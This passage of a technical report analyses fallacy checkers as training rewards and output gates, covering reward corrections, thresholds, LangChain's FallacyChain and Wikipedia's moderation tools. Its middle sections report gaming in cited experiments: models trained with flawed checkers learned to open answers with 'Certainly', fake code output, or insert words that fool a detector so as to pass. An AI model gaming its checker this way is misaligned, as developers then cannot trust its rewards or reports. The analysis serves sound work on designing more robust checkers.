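For a fallacy checker, ρ0 is 1 − TPR, ρ1 is the FPR, and the denominator is J. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, the rates in their main test with artificial errors, a reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7, or about 1.286, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.1/0.7, or about −0.143. Good answers earn a reward of 1 80% of the time, so they average 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. Bad answers earn it 10% of the time, so they average 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. A perfect checker would give the same averages.

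Individual rewards are still wrong, and a low J makes them vary more widely. For the DeBERTa classifier trained only on CoCoLoFa, an unflagged argument would get 0.84/0.20 = 4.2 and a flagged one −0.16/0.20 = −0.8. The gap between these rewards is five times the original, so every wrong flag has five times the effect.

A second method needs only ρ1 and doesn't divide by J. Each rewarded answer gets a weight of ρ1 in the training update, and each unrewarded one gets ρ1 − 1. With the same rates as before, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for good answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for bad ones, so the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect checker, at 0.7 times the size.

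Whichever correction developers use, they have to apply it after GRPO normalises the rewards or use it in place of the normalised values. Cai and colleagues point out that if developers correct the rewards first, normalisation cancels the correction, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any shift or rescaling.

To estimate ρ1 during training, Cai and colleagues use an appeals mechanism, in which a small language model rechecks a random sample of the answers that the main checker rejected. Suppose a fallacy checker flags 200 of 1,000 arguments, and a second model rechecks 20 of them and clears 6. This suggests that about 60 of the 200 flags are wrong. If the 800 unflagged arguments are all valid, there are about 860 valid arguments in total, and ρ1 is 60/860, or about 7%. That assumption suits a maths checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer,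 and a few missed fallacies would change the estimate only slightly. The error is larger if the second model makes the same mistakes as the first, because it then confirms wrong flags and the estimate of ρ1 is too low.

The gains were modest with real checkers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.1% on six maths tests after training with a rule-based checker, and 43.1% with appeals and the second correction. Training with rewards directly from a language-model judge gave only 29.6%. The corrections also helped when the errors depended on format. In that case, the checker rejected 5% of good answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of bad answers. Training without correction lowered a smaller Qwen model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9% respectively.

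But this approach doesn't work for some errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the wrong labels were the model's own typical mistakes, and the second correction failed even when it used the true error rates. They found no test of either correction against errors that the model could learn to trigger.

### When the checker objects to a whole scheme

Random errors cancel out over training because a checker that wrongly penalizes a valid argument once will probably reward it the next time. A checker that reacts to an argument's scheme makes the same mistake whenever a valid argument uses that scheme, and the Scheme Foils audit found classifiers that tend to do this.

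In the invented example below, a model writes 1,000 arguments, 300 of which appeal to experts. One in ten arguments is fallacious, whether or not it appeals to experts. The checker flags 60% of both valid and fallacious appeals to experts, but it judges the other arguments well.

| Kind of argument | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid appeals to experts | 270 | 162 | 60% |
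| Fallacious appeals to experts | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Other valid arguments | 630 | 32 | 5% |
| Other fallacious arguments | 70 | 63 | 90% |

Overall, the checker catches 81% of fallacies and flags about 21% of valid arguments, so J is about 0.60 and training looks safe. Among appeals to experts, however, J is zero, and the penalty can't teach the model to tell a climatologist from a talk-show host. It still teaches the model to avoid both, because an appeal to an expert earns the reward 40% of the time and the other arguments earn it 86% of the time on average. If the model replaced all its appeals with arguments like its others, the flag rate would halve, from 27% to 13.5%, while exactly as many arguments were fallacious as before. (In practice, the penalty would also reduce the other fallacies, which the checker detects well.)

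Correcting the rewards wouldn't solve this. The overall error rates don't distinguish between schemes, and a separate correction for appeals to experts would require dividing by J, which is zero for those appeals.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors of this kind by adding deliberate flaws to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. They trained the models Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums with several decimal numbers. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the models stopped using it and eventually did almost as well as with a perfect checker. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer that a language detector classed as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the detector misclassify its answers.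 Both still got better at arithmetic, though more slowly.

Egashira and colleagues class these results as delays, but the same adaptation could do lasting harm to a model's arguments. A sum is just as correct in Chinese, whereas an argument about the climate is usually weaker if it avoids citing climatologists. This harm could occur without adding a single fallacy, so an evaluation that counts only fallacies would miss it. Developers can look for it by counting how often the model uses each scheme before and after training, and having people judge whether the valid uses have become rarer.

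The opposite flaw, accepting wrong answers, did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and stopped improving early, because almost every answer earned the reward. When the word was "python", they learned to write code with an invented output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The difference depended on how often the model already wrote the rewarded phrase and on whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than the rest. A flaw that accepted fewer wrong answers at the start could do more harm. For example, accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer was worse than accepting them on both, probably because it pushed the models towards answers that were too high or too low.

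Turning off flags for appeals to experts makes sense in a tool for readers, but these results count against doing it in training. Every such appeal would earn the reward, compared with 86% of other arguments, so the model would probably write more of them, good and bad. Leaving appeals to experts out of the group before calculating the advantages would be safer, because the checker would then neither encourage nor discourage them. More generally, a model may learn to satisfy the checker instead of reasoning better.

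When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker in every tenth step, runs that had levelled off improved almost as much as clean ones. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect checker in every second step, and the models generally kept producing the rewarded pattern while also learning to give correct answers. For arguments, careful human labelling is the nearest thing to a perfect checker. With 256 answers per step, labelling every tenth step of a 500-step run would mean reading 12,800 arguments, so it may be less work to fix the checker first.

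Gupta and Joshi reviewed the literature and concluded that the pattern of errors matters more than how often they occur. This fits the arithmetic experiments and the smaller judge's results. However, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Fewer fallacies, less reliable flags

If the penalty works, fallacies become rarer and each flag is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the tuned Llama-3.1-8B keeps the same TPR and FPR throughout training, while the share of fallacious arguments falls from 20% to 2%. Correct flags drop from 196 to 20 per 1,000 arguments, wrong flags rise from 75 to 91, and precision falls from 72% to 18%.

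GRPO makes this worse because it gives a flag more weight when flags are rare. A flagged argument gets an advantage of −1.73 when it is one of two in a group of eight, but −2.65 when it is the only one. Late in training, the typical penalty is therefore harsher and more often undeserved. Random mistakes would still average out, since J hasn't changed. But if the remaining false alarms fall mostly on valid appeals to experts, further training mainly removes those appeals.

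The error rates may also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. If a fallacy checker's TPR fell to 17% and its FPR stayed at 9.3%, J would be about 0.08 and learning would nearly stop. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a fallacy checker, measuring them midway through training as well would show when to change the threshold.

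The next example shows how much the threshold matters, using the invented checker with five scores from the beginning of this report and a model whose arguments are fallacious 20% of the time. The gap is again the average difference in advantage between valid and fallacious arguments in groups of eight.

| Lowest score penalised | J | Gap in advantage | Valid arguments penalised per 1,000 arguments |
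|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 1.09 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 1.31 | 25 |
| 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.38 | 55 |
| 0.30 | 0.69 | 1.40 | 97 |

The lowest of these thresholds has the highest J and the largest gap, but not by much. A threshold of 0.60 keeps about 94% of that gap and penalises only a quarter as many valid arguments. The slightly smaller gap is worth accepting if the errors might follow a pattern.

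The threshold should also rise as fallacies become rarer. Suppose a developer wants to penalise arguments that are more likely fallacious than valid, using scores calibrated when 20% of arguments were fallacious. If that share falls to 5%, a score of 0.5 means a probability of only about 0.17, so the threshold has to rise from 0.5 to about 0.83. Training removes the easily detected fallacies first, so the developer should check the new threshold against newly labelled arguments.

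### Fixed and scaled penalties

A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward for every flagged argument, however sure the checker is. A scaled penalty subtracts more when an argument is more likely to be fallacious. For example, if the penalty equals the calibrated probability of a fallacy, an argument with a probability of 0.95 loses 0.95 and one with 0.30 loses 0.30.

With the scaled penalty, the invented checker would take an average of 0.62 from fallacious arguments and 0.10 from valid ones. In a large group, this gap is about 1.81 standard deviations, compared with 1.66 for the best fixed threshold. The scaled penalty does slightly better because it uses the difference between a score of 0.60 and one of 0.95, which a fixed penalty does not use.

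The only experimental support in the survey is indirect. Gupta and Joshi describe a maths study in which models used the majority of their own answers as the label. Results improved in all 15 comparisons when answers accepted by a checker were given more weight, even though only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were correct. Discarding the answers it rejected made the results worse. This suggests that an unreliable checker does less harm when its output adjusts a weight than when it decides the outcome, though weighting votes is a different task from penalising arguments.

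With GRPO, scaling the penalty by the checker's probability can backfire. Suppose that 10% of a model's appeals to experts and 5% of its other arguments are fallacious, and that a calibrated checker can't tell good arguments from bad ones within either type. It gives every appeal a probability of 0.10 and every other argument 0.05. In a group with four of each, the standard deviation is 0.025, so the appeals get an advantage of −1 and the others +1. They would get the same advantages if the checker gave the appeals a probability of 1 and the others 0. A fixed penalty with a threshold of 0.5 would not have penalized any of the eight.

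Developers can avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. The advantages would then be −0.025 and +0.025, a twentieth of what they would be if the checker were certain. Developers could also combine scaling with a threshold by setting the penalty to zero below a minimum probability.

A scaled penalty needs recalibrating during training too. If the scores are still calibrated for 20% of arguments being fallacious when only 5% are, an argument that should lose 0.17 will lose 0.5.

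## Blocking or rewriting output: LangChain's FallacyChain

A gate acts on an answer the model has already written, unlike a training penalty. One public example of a gate for fallacies is FallacyChain, a component of LangChain, an open-source framework for building applications on language models.

### How FallacyChain works

LangChain's guide, *Logical Fallacy chain*, presents FallacyChain as a way to remove fallacies from model output so that users can trust what they read. The reference page, *fallacy_removal*, describes it as a self-review modelled on Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles.

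LangChain's code first prompts a model to answer the user's question. It then prompts a model with the question and answer to check for one fallacy, such as offering only two options when others clearly exist. If the check finds a problem, the code prompts for a rewrite, which replaces the answer. The code repeats the check and any needed rewrite for each fallacy on the list, always using the latest version of the answer.

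In the guide's example, a model instructed to argue badly outputs the argument that the earth is round because a professor says so and everyone believes the professor. The critique identifies an appeal to authority and an appeal to popularity. The rewrite cites photos from space, ships disappearing over the horizon and the earth's curved shadow on the moon.

Under the critique prompt, the model should end with "No fallacy critique needed" if it finds nothing material, and the code rewrites the answer unless that phrase appears. A critique that clears the answer in slightly different words, such as "no critique needed", triggers a rewrite. The code uses no score or numerical threshold. According to LangChain's *LogicalFallacy* reference page, a developer can set only a fallacy's name, critique request and revision request, all as text. LangChain's documentation gives no error rates.

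The default prompts may encourage false alarms. The original code, published with the guide *Removing logical fallacies from model output*, includes two worked examples of critiques, and both report a fallacy. Many of the requests also instruct the model to identify ways the answer commits the fallacy, which resembles the exercise that led Boudry's students to find fallacies everywhere. Adding an example of a sound answer and using a neutral question might help, but a developer would have to measure the effect.

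Running more checks also increases the risk of needless rewrites. The original list has 19 fallacies, and the code's helper function returns them all by default. If each check wrongly objected to 1% of sound answers and the errors were independent, about 17% of sound answers would get at least one needless rewrite. Keeping that share to 1% would require an error rate of about 0.05% per check. The list still omits appeals to authority, the fallacy in the first worked example.

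Some parts of the code may not work. If the critique found nothing worth changing, the model is supposed to return "No revisions needed", which the code would then give the user as the answer. The code also passes the rewriting instruction under a different name from the one in the original prompt, so the rewriting step would probably stop with an error unless the developer supplied a new prompt. The guide's example selects a fallacy called "correction", which isn't among the 19. The only automated test published with the original code checks how the code trims the text of a critique, not whether it finds fallacies.

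FallacyChain is no longer maintained. It is part of the langchain-experimental package, and LangChain announced on the package's download page that it was retiring the package. ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, lists the code repository as archived, with the last change on 22 May 2026. It also counted about 2.5 million downloads of the package in a month, but the package has many other components, so this doesn't show how many people use FallacyChain.

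### Withholding an answer or changing it

A gate can withhold an answer or, like FallacyChain, rewrite it. If a gate withholds an answer by mistake, the user loses a sound answer. How much this matters depends on how useful the answer was and how easily the user can find another. If the gate shows a message, the user at least knows that something is missing.

A mistaken rewrite may do no harm if it changes only the wording, but it can also do more harm than withholding the output, because the user receives a worse argument and has no reason to suspect it. If a gate wrongly flags the climatologist's claim about hotter summers, a rewrite might remove the reference to the climatologist and leave the prediction without support, or it might add invented evidence.

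A rewrite can also change the conclusion. In the second worked example in FallacyChain's prompts, a model's answer is against more spending on a school music program because playing the piccolo won't improve anyone's maths. The example's rewrite replaces this with a call for more evidence before deciding, which is more careful but drops the original position. A user who had asked for the case against the program wouldn't get one.

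Rewriting also removes a fallacy only if the rewrite succeeds. Let s be the share of correctly flagged fallacies that it repairs, and d the harm of rewriting a valid argument. Rewriting is better than leaving the arguments alone when

π·TPR·s·C_FN > (1 − π)·FPR·d

With the tuned Llama-3.1-8B from Singh's Reddit test and a base rate of 20%, d can be up to 2.6 times the harm of a miss if every repair succeeds, but only 1.3 times if half do. Nobody has published s or d for FallacyChain. The code doesn't check a rewrite for fallacies earlier in the list, and it doesn't check the last rewrite at all, so a repair that introduces another fallacy can reach the user.

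### What a gate blocks

The tuned Llama's TPR of 98.0% and FPR of 9.3% give an idea of what a withholding gate would do. With a base rate of 20%, 1,000 single arguments would divide as follows.

| | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious | 196 | 4 |
| Valid | 74 | 726 |

The gate reduces the share of fallacies from 20% of the arguments written to about 0.55% of those delivered. But it also blocks 74 valid arguments, or 7.4% of everything the model wrote. An operator who inspects only the delivered text will see the low fallacy rate but not the blocked valid arguments. At a base rate of 5%, the gate blocks 88 valid arguments and 49 fallacies.

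Longer answers make this much worse if one flag is enough to block the whole answer. An answer with n valid arguments escapes only if the checker passes all of them, so if the errors are independent,

chance of a wrong block = 1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

| Valid arguments in the answer | Chance of a wrong block at an FPR of 9.3% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 86% |

The share of ten-argument answers wrongly blocked could be from 44% to 80%, because Singh's sample of 150 valid arguments leaves the false positive rate uncertain. To wrongly block no more than 1% of these answers, the gate would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% per argument, roughly a ninetieth of the measured rate.

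Real answers also contain some fallacies. If 5% of arguments are fallacious and fallacies occur independently, about 60 of every 100 answers with ten arguments will contain no fallacies. The gate would deliver about 23 of these and block 37. It would also block almost all of the other 40, including many with nine sound arguments and one bad one. Deleting only the flagged arguments would lose far less, about one valid argument in eleven, though an answer may stop making sense if a later step depends on a deleted argument.

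### When errors occur together

A checker's errors within one answer are unlikely to be independent, because the arguments share a topic, a style and often a scheme. In the extreme case, the checker would wrongly flag either every argument in a valid answer or none of them, so it would block 9.3% of valid answers regardless of length.

For a case in between, suppose that one answer in ten consists entirely of appeals to experts. The checker wrongly flags 60% of the valid arguments in those answers and 3.7% of the valid arguments in the rest, so the average FPR is still 9.3%. With ten valid arguments per answer, the gate blocks about 38% of valid answers, compared with 62% in the independent calculation. It blocks 31% of the ordinary answers but practically all of those that rely on experts, so users who ask about climate science or medicine might never get an answer, even though the overall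 rate is lower.

A developer should therefore measure how often the gate blocks complete valid answers, separately for each main topic and scheme. The formula for independent errors gives a useful first estimate, but it can be wrong about both the overall rate and whom the errors affect.

### How many valid arguments a test needs

If a checker has a true false-positive rate (FPR) of f, the chance that it flags none of n valid arguments is (1 − f)ⁿ. When it flags none, the 95% upper limit on its FPR is the value of f that makes this chance 5%, or about 3/n. For 150 valid arguments, the number in Singh's test, that limit is about 2%. Supporting an FPR below 0.1% takes about 3,000 valid arguments with no false flags.

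One false flag raises the requirement to about 4,700 arguments, and two raise it to about 6,300. The checker's true FPR also has to be well below the limit for it to have a fair chance of passing. At a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of checking 3,000 valid arguments without a false flag. At 0.01%, the chance would be 74%.

These numbers assume that errors are independent, but testing whole answers removes that assumption for errors within an answer. If the gate wrongly blocks none of about 300 valid answers, that supports a wrong-block rate below 1% per answer, as long as the test answers are a random sample of the valid answers the gate will receive. This saves no reading if each answer has ten arguments, because labellers still have to check all 3,000 arguments.

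Labelling may be the main obstacle. If 1% of the arguments labelled valid are actually fallacious, a good checker will correctly flag about 30 of the 3,000 and appear to fail. Someone can recheck every flagged argument, but people disagree about fallacies far more than 0.1% of the time. In Singh's test, the two annotators disagreed on about 12% of the arguments they both labelled. An FPR below 0.1% may therefore mean little unless the operator limits the gate to fallacies nearly everyone recognises.

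### Trying again until an answer passes

FallacyChain has the model rewrite its answer once after each objection, but a developer could easily add a loop that keeps generating answers until one passes. This looks attractive if each answer is a single argument, 20% of arguments are fallacious and the checker's errors are random. The model then needs about 1.4 attempts on average, and only 0.55% of the final arguments are fallacious.

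However, the loop selects arguments the checker tends to pass, which aren't necessarily well reasoned. In the previous section's example, the checker flagged 60% of a model's appeals to experts, whether they were good or bad. If the model discards flagged arguments and tries again, appeals to experts fall from 30% of its arguments to 17%. Fallacies fall from 10% of its arguments to 2.6%, but the share of fallacies that are appeals to experts rises from 30% to 63%. The loop produces these changes without the model learning anything.

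Retrying also favours answers that give fewer reasons. If half of a model's first drafts contain two valid arguments and the other half contain ten, an FPR of 9.3% lets through 82% of the short answers but only 38% of the long ones. About 69% of the delivered answers are then short. An answer that states a conclusion without arguing for it would pass most easily.

If the loop shows each critique to the rewriter, the rewriter may keep the bad reasoning and remove only the words that set off the checker. Rechecking the same text is no safer if the checker's verdicts vary at random, because a fallacious argument with a 2% chance of passing each check has a 9.6% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

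Limiting attempts keeps costs down but affects users unequally. If errors are independent across attempts, about 24% of valid ten-argument answers still fail after three attempts. In the example with expert-based answers, nearly all such answers would fail every time. An operator should record how many attempts each answer took and compare first drafts with delivered versions, checking for lost evidence, changed conclusions and fallacies.

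### Wikipedia's thresholds for people and for bots

Wikipedia is a comparable case outside argumentation, because both volunteers and software act on scores for suspicious edits. A system called ORES estimates how likely an edit is to be damaging. MediaWiki's *ORES review tool* describes an interface that highlights possibly damaging edits for human reviewers. The interface's developers deliberately set a low threshold for highlighting, whereas anti-vandalism bots use a high one.

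A developers' task titled *more better model information and threshold optimizations* gives figures for English Wikipedia. At a threshold of 0.148, the model caught 90.8% of damaging edits and let reviewers skip 74.3% of all edits, leaving 25.7% to check. Assuming 4% of edits were damaging, only about 14% of the highlighted edits would be damaging, but reviewers would still have far less to read than if they checked every edit.

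The developers also created several filters for reviewers. In November 2016, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, where they track their work, defined three levels for damaging edits. The widest found most damaging edits but was less accurate, the middle one found half, and the strictest found only the most obvious 30%. According to *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, the strictest was right more than 90% of the time on English Wikipedia. In another Phabricator discussion, a developer explained that people who want to catch nearly all bad edits need a recall of about 90%, while people who want to know which edits they can safely ignore need a precision of at least 99%.

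A classifier's score doesn't directly give its precision. According to a comment on Wikimedia Phabricator, a score of 75% gave a precision of only about 45%. In one set of results discussed there, precision was 56% at a score of 85% and 100% at 95%. A fallacy gate's precision could rise similarly steeply over a narrow range of scores, and an operator who tested only a few widely spaced thresholds would miss the rise.

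ClueBot NG, a program that automatically undoes suspected vandalism on English Wikipedia, has a much stricter limit on false positives. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a participant explains that the bot's false-positive rate was set at 0.25%, which determined how much vandalism it caught. Fixing the false-positive rate this way is the Neyman–Pearson approach. The limit is about a thirty-seventh of the tuned Llama's measured FPR. Even at 0.25% per argument, a fallacy gate would wrongly block about 2.5% of valid ten-argument answers if its errors were independent.

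Automoderator is a newer tool that reverts edits scoring at or above a threshold chosen by each wiki's community. Under its specification on Wikimedia Phabricator, the default threshold is 1 and any value below 0.95 counts as 0.95, so that a community can't accidentally set it far too low. In an interview on archive.tw, Chris Albon, who said "we made" the tool "at the Foundation", recalled a threshold of about 0.985 on Turkish Wikipedia.

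These sources confirm that Wikipedia uses a low threshold for highlighting edits for people to check and a strict one for reverting edits automatically, but they don't include measurements of one checker in both roles. Automoderator uses what Wikimedia Phabricator calls revert-risk models, which are separate from the ORES models, so the scores of 0.985 in one system and 0.148 in the other aren't on the same scale.

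Wikipedia's case for caution applies even more strongly to a gate on answers. Anyone can restore a reverted edit from the page's history, but a user can't recover an answer that the gate never showed. People also agree more readily that swear words in an article are vandalism than that an argument is a hasty generalisation. Another reason to set a high threshold is that a missed fallacy could do less harm than missed vandalism. A fallacy in a private answer may affect one person, while vandalism can mislead every later reader of the page.

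Wikipedia also checks edits before publication, using edit filters that compare each new edit with fixed conditions and can log it, tag it, warn the editor or refuse it. *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes, quotes Wikipedia's guidance that a filter should usually not refuse edits if more than a very small share of its matches are false positives. Google's stricter rule for checks that stop code from compiling is similar.

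### Second checkers, reviewers, warnings and appeals

The simplest way to reduce false blocks is to block only when two checkers both flag the same argument. If both had the tuned Llama's error rates and made independent mistakes, the combined FPR would be 0.093 × 0.093, or about 0.9%, and the TPR would fall only to 96%. The gate would then wrongly block about 8% of answers containing ten valid arguments.

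However, two language models probably share many mistakes. If the second checker confirmed half of the first one's false alarms, the FPR would be about 4.7% and the gate would wrongly block 38% of those answers. An operator can measure this overlap by running both checkers on the same valid arguments and counting how many both flag. A second checker that answers the critical question for each scheme is more likely to help than the same model with a slightly different prompt.

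Another option is to block only the highest scores and send the middle range to a person. The invented checker from the beginning of this report scores 1,000 arguments, with a cost of 9 for a wrong block and 1 for a miss. The gate blocks everything that scores 0.95 and delivers everything that scores 0.05. That leaves 160 arguments with scores between 0.30 and 0.60, 68 of them fallacious and 92 valid. The next table gives the total cost of errors for each way of handling them, excluding the reviewer's time.

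| Treatment of the 160 arguments | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|
| Block them all | 910 |
| Deliver them unmarked | 150 |
| Send them to a reviewer who is always right | 82 |
| Send them to a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time | 172 |
| Deliver them with a warning | 119 |

Human review helps here only if the reviewer is wrong less than about 7.6% of the time. If the annotators in Singh's test made independent mistakes, their 12% disagreement would imply an error rate of about 6% each, but arguments with middling scores are probably harder to judge than average. Reviewing a narrower band is safer. If the reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time sees only the 50 arguments scoring 0.60, and the gate delivers everything scoring lower, the cost is 141.

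The width of the band also depends on the cost of the reviewer's time. If the reviewer makes no mistakes and their time costs R per argument, review is worthwhile when both p·C_FN and (1 − p)·C_FP exceed R. With C_FN = 1, C_FP = 9 and R = 0.2, review is worthwhile for calibrated probabilities between 0.2 and about 0.98. Review takes too long for most live conversations, but it could work for a report due to be published the next day.

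Delivering an argument with a warning lets the reader judge it. The cost of 119 is based on two invented assumptions, that readers heed 80% of correct warnings and that a wrong warning is a quarter as bad as a miss. In a Wikimedia Phabricator discussion of Automoderator, a developer suggested a similar approach, in which a second, "marginal" threshold could tag an edit or send a notification instead of reverting it. In the same comment, the developer recommended writing the code to take no action by default. FallacyChain, by contrast, rewrites an answer unless it finds the phrase that clears it.

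Appeals reduce the harm of a wrong block by letting the user get the answer after a short delay. If a wrong block does nine times as much harm as a miss, but only as much as a miss when the user appeals, then at a base rate of 20% the tuned Llama's gate would be worth using only if about 80% of wrongly blocked users appealed. That is a lot to expect from people who can't see the blocked answer. The calculation also ignores the fallacies that users would release by appealing against correct blocks.

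Easy appeals also matter. Automoderator's stated aims on Wikimedia Phabricator include giving editors a clear way to report a wrongful revert or get the edit reinstated. During ClueBot NG's trial, one participant called it discouraging to feel like a machine's prey and then face an arduous appeals process. When a gate silently rewrites answers, users don't know there is anything to appeal. FallacyChain can return the original answer and all the critiques with the final version, but this option is off by default, and the developer would still have to show the original and critiques to the user.

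Appeals also show the operator wrong blocks but not missed fallacies, because nobody appeals against an answer that the gate delivered. An operator who adjusts the threshold only in response to appeals will therefore keep raising it. A trial period avoids this problem. Wikimedia Phabricator lists a planned Automoderator setting that would log what the tool would have done without reverting anything. A fallacy gate with the same setting could collect test cases from real answers without withholding any, and labellers could then read samples of both flagged and unflagged arguments.

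### When a gate is better than a flag

A gate has to do better than a flag on the same argument, not just better than having no checker. Let p be the probability that the argument is fallacious, and a the share of correct flags that readers heed. Let G be the harm of blocking a valid argument, and F the harm of showing it with a flag, including the reader's time and any mistaken distrust.

If the gate blocks the argument, the expected cost is (1 − p)·G. If readers see it with a flag, they still accept some fallacies, and the expected cost is p·(1 − a)·C_FN + (1 − p)·F. Blocking is therefore better when

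p·(1 − a)·C_FN > (1 − p)·(G − F)

The left side is the harm from fallacies that readers would accept despite the flag, and the right side is the extra harm of losing a valid argument altogether. A gate is easiest to justify when readers ignore correct flags, when accepting a fallacy does serious damage, or when a blocked answer is easy to replace.

It also has an advantage when nobody reads the output before something acts on it. If a program passes a model's answer straight to another program, a flag that neither program uses has no effect, so a and F are both zero. The condition then becomes the comparison with having no checker, and the break-even cost ratios from earlier apply.

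The requirement is much stricter when readers pay attention to flags. Suppose they heed 80% of correct flags, a wrong flag is a quarter as bad as a miss, and a wrong block is nine times as bad as a miss. Flagging is then better than doing nothing when p exceeds about 0.24, and blocking is better than flagging only when p exceeds about 0.98. An operator with calibrated scores would flag arguments between those two values and block only those above the higher one. Blocking a whole group of arguments is better than flagging them only if the gate makes at least about 44 correct blocks for each wrong one. At a base rate of 20% and ClueBot NG's false-positive rate of 0.25%, the gate could meet that requirement if it caught at least 44% of the fallacies.
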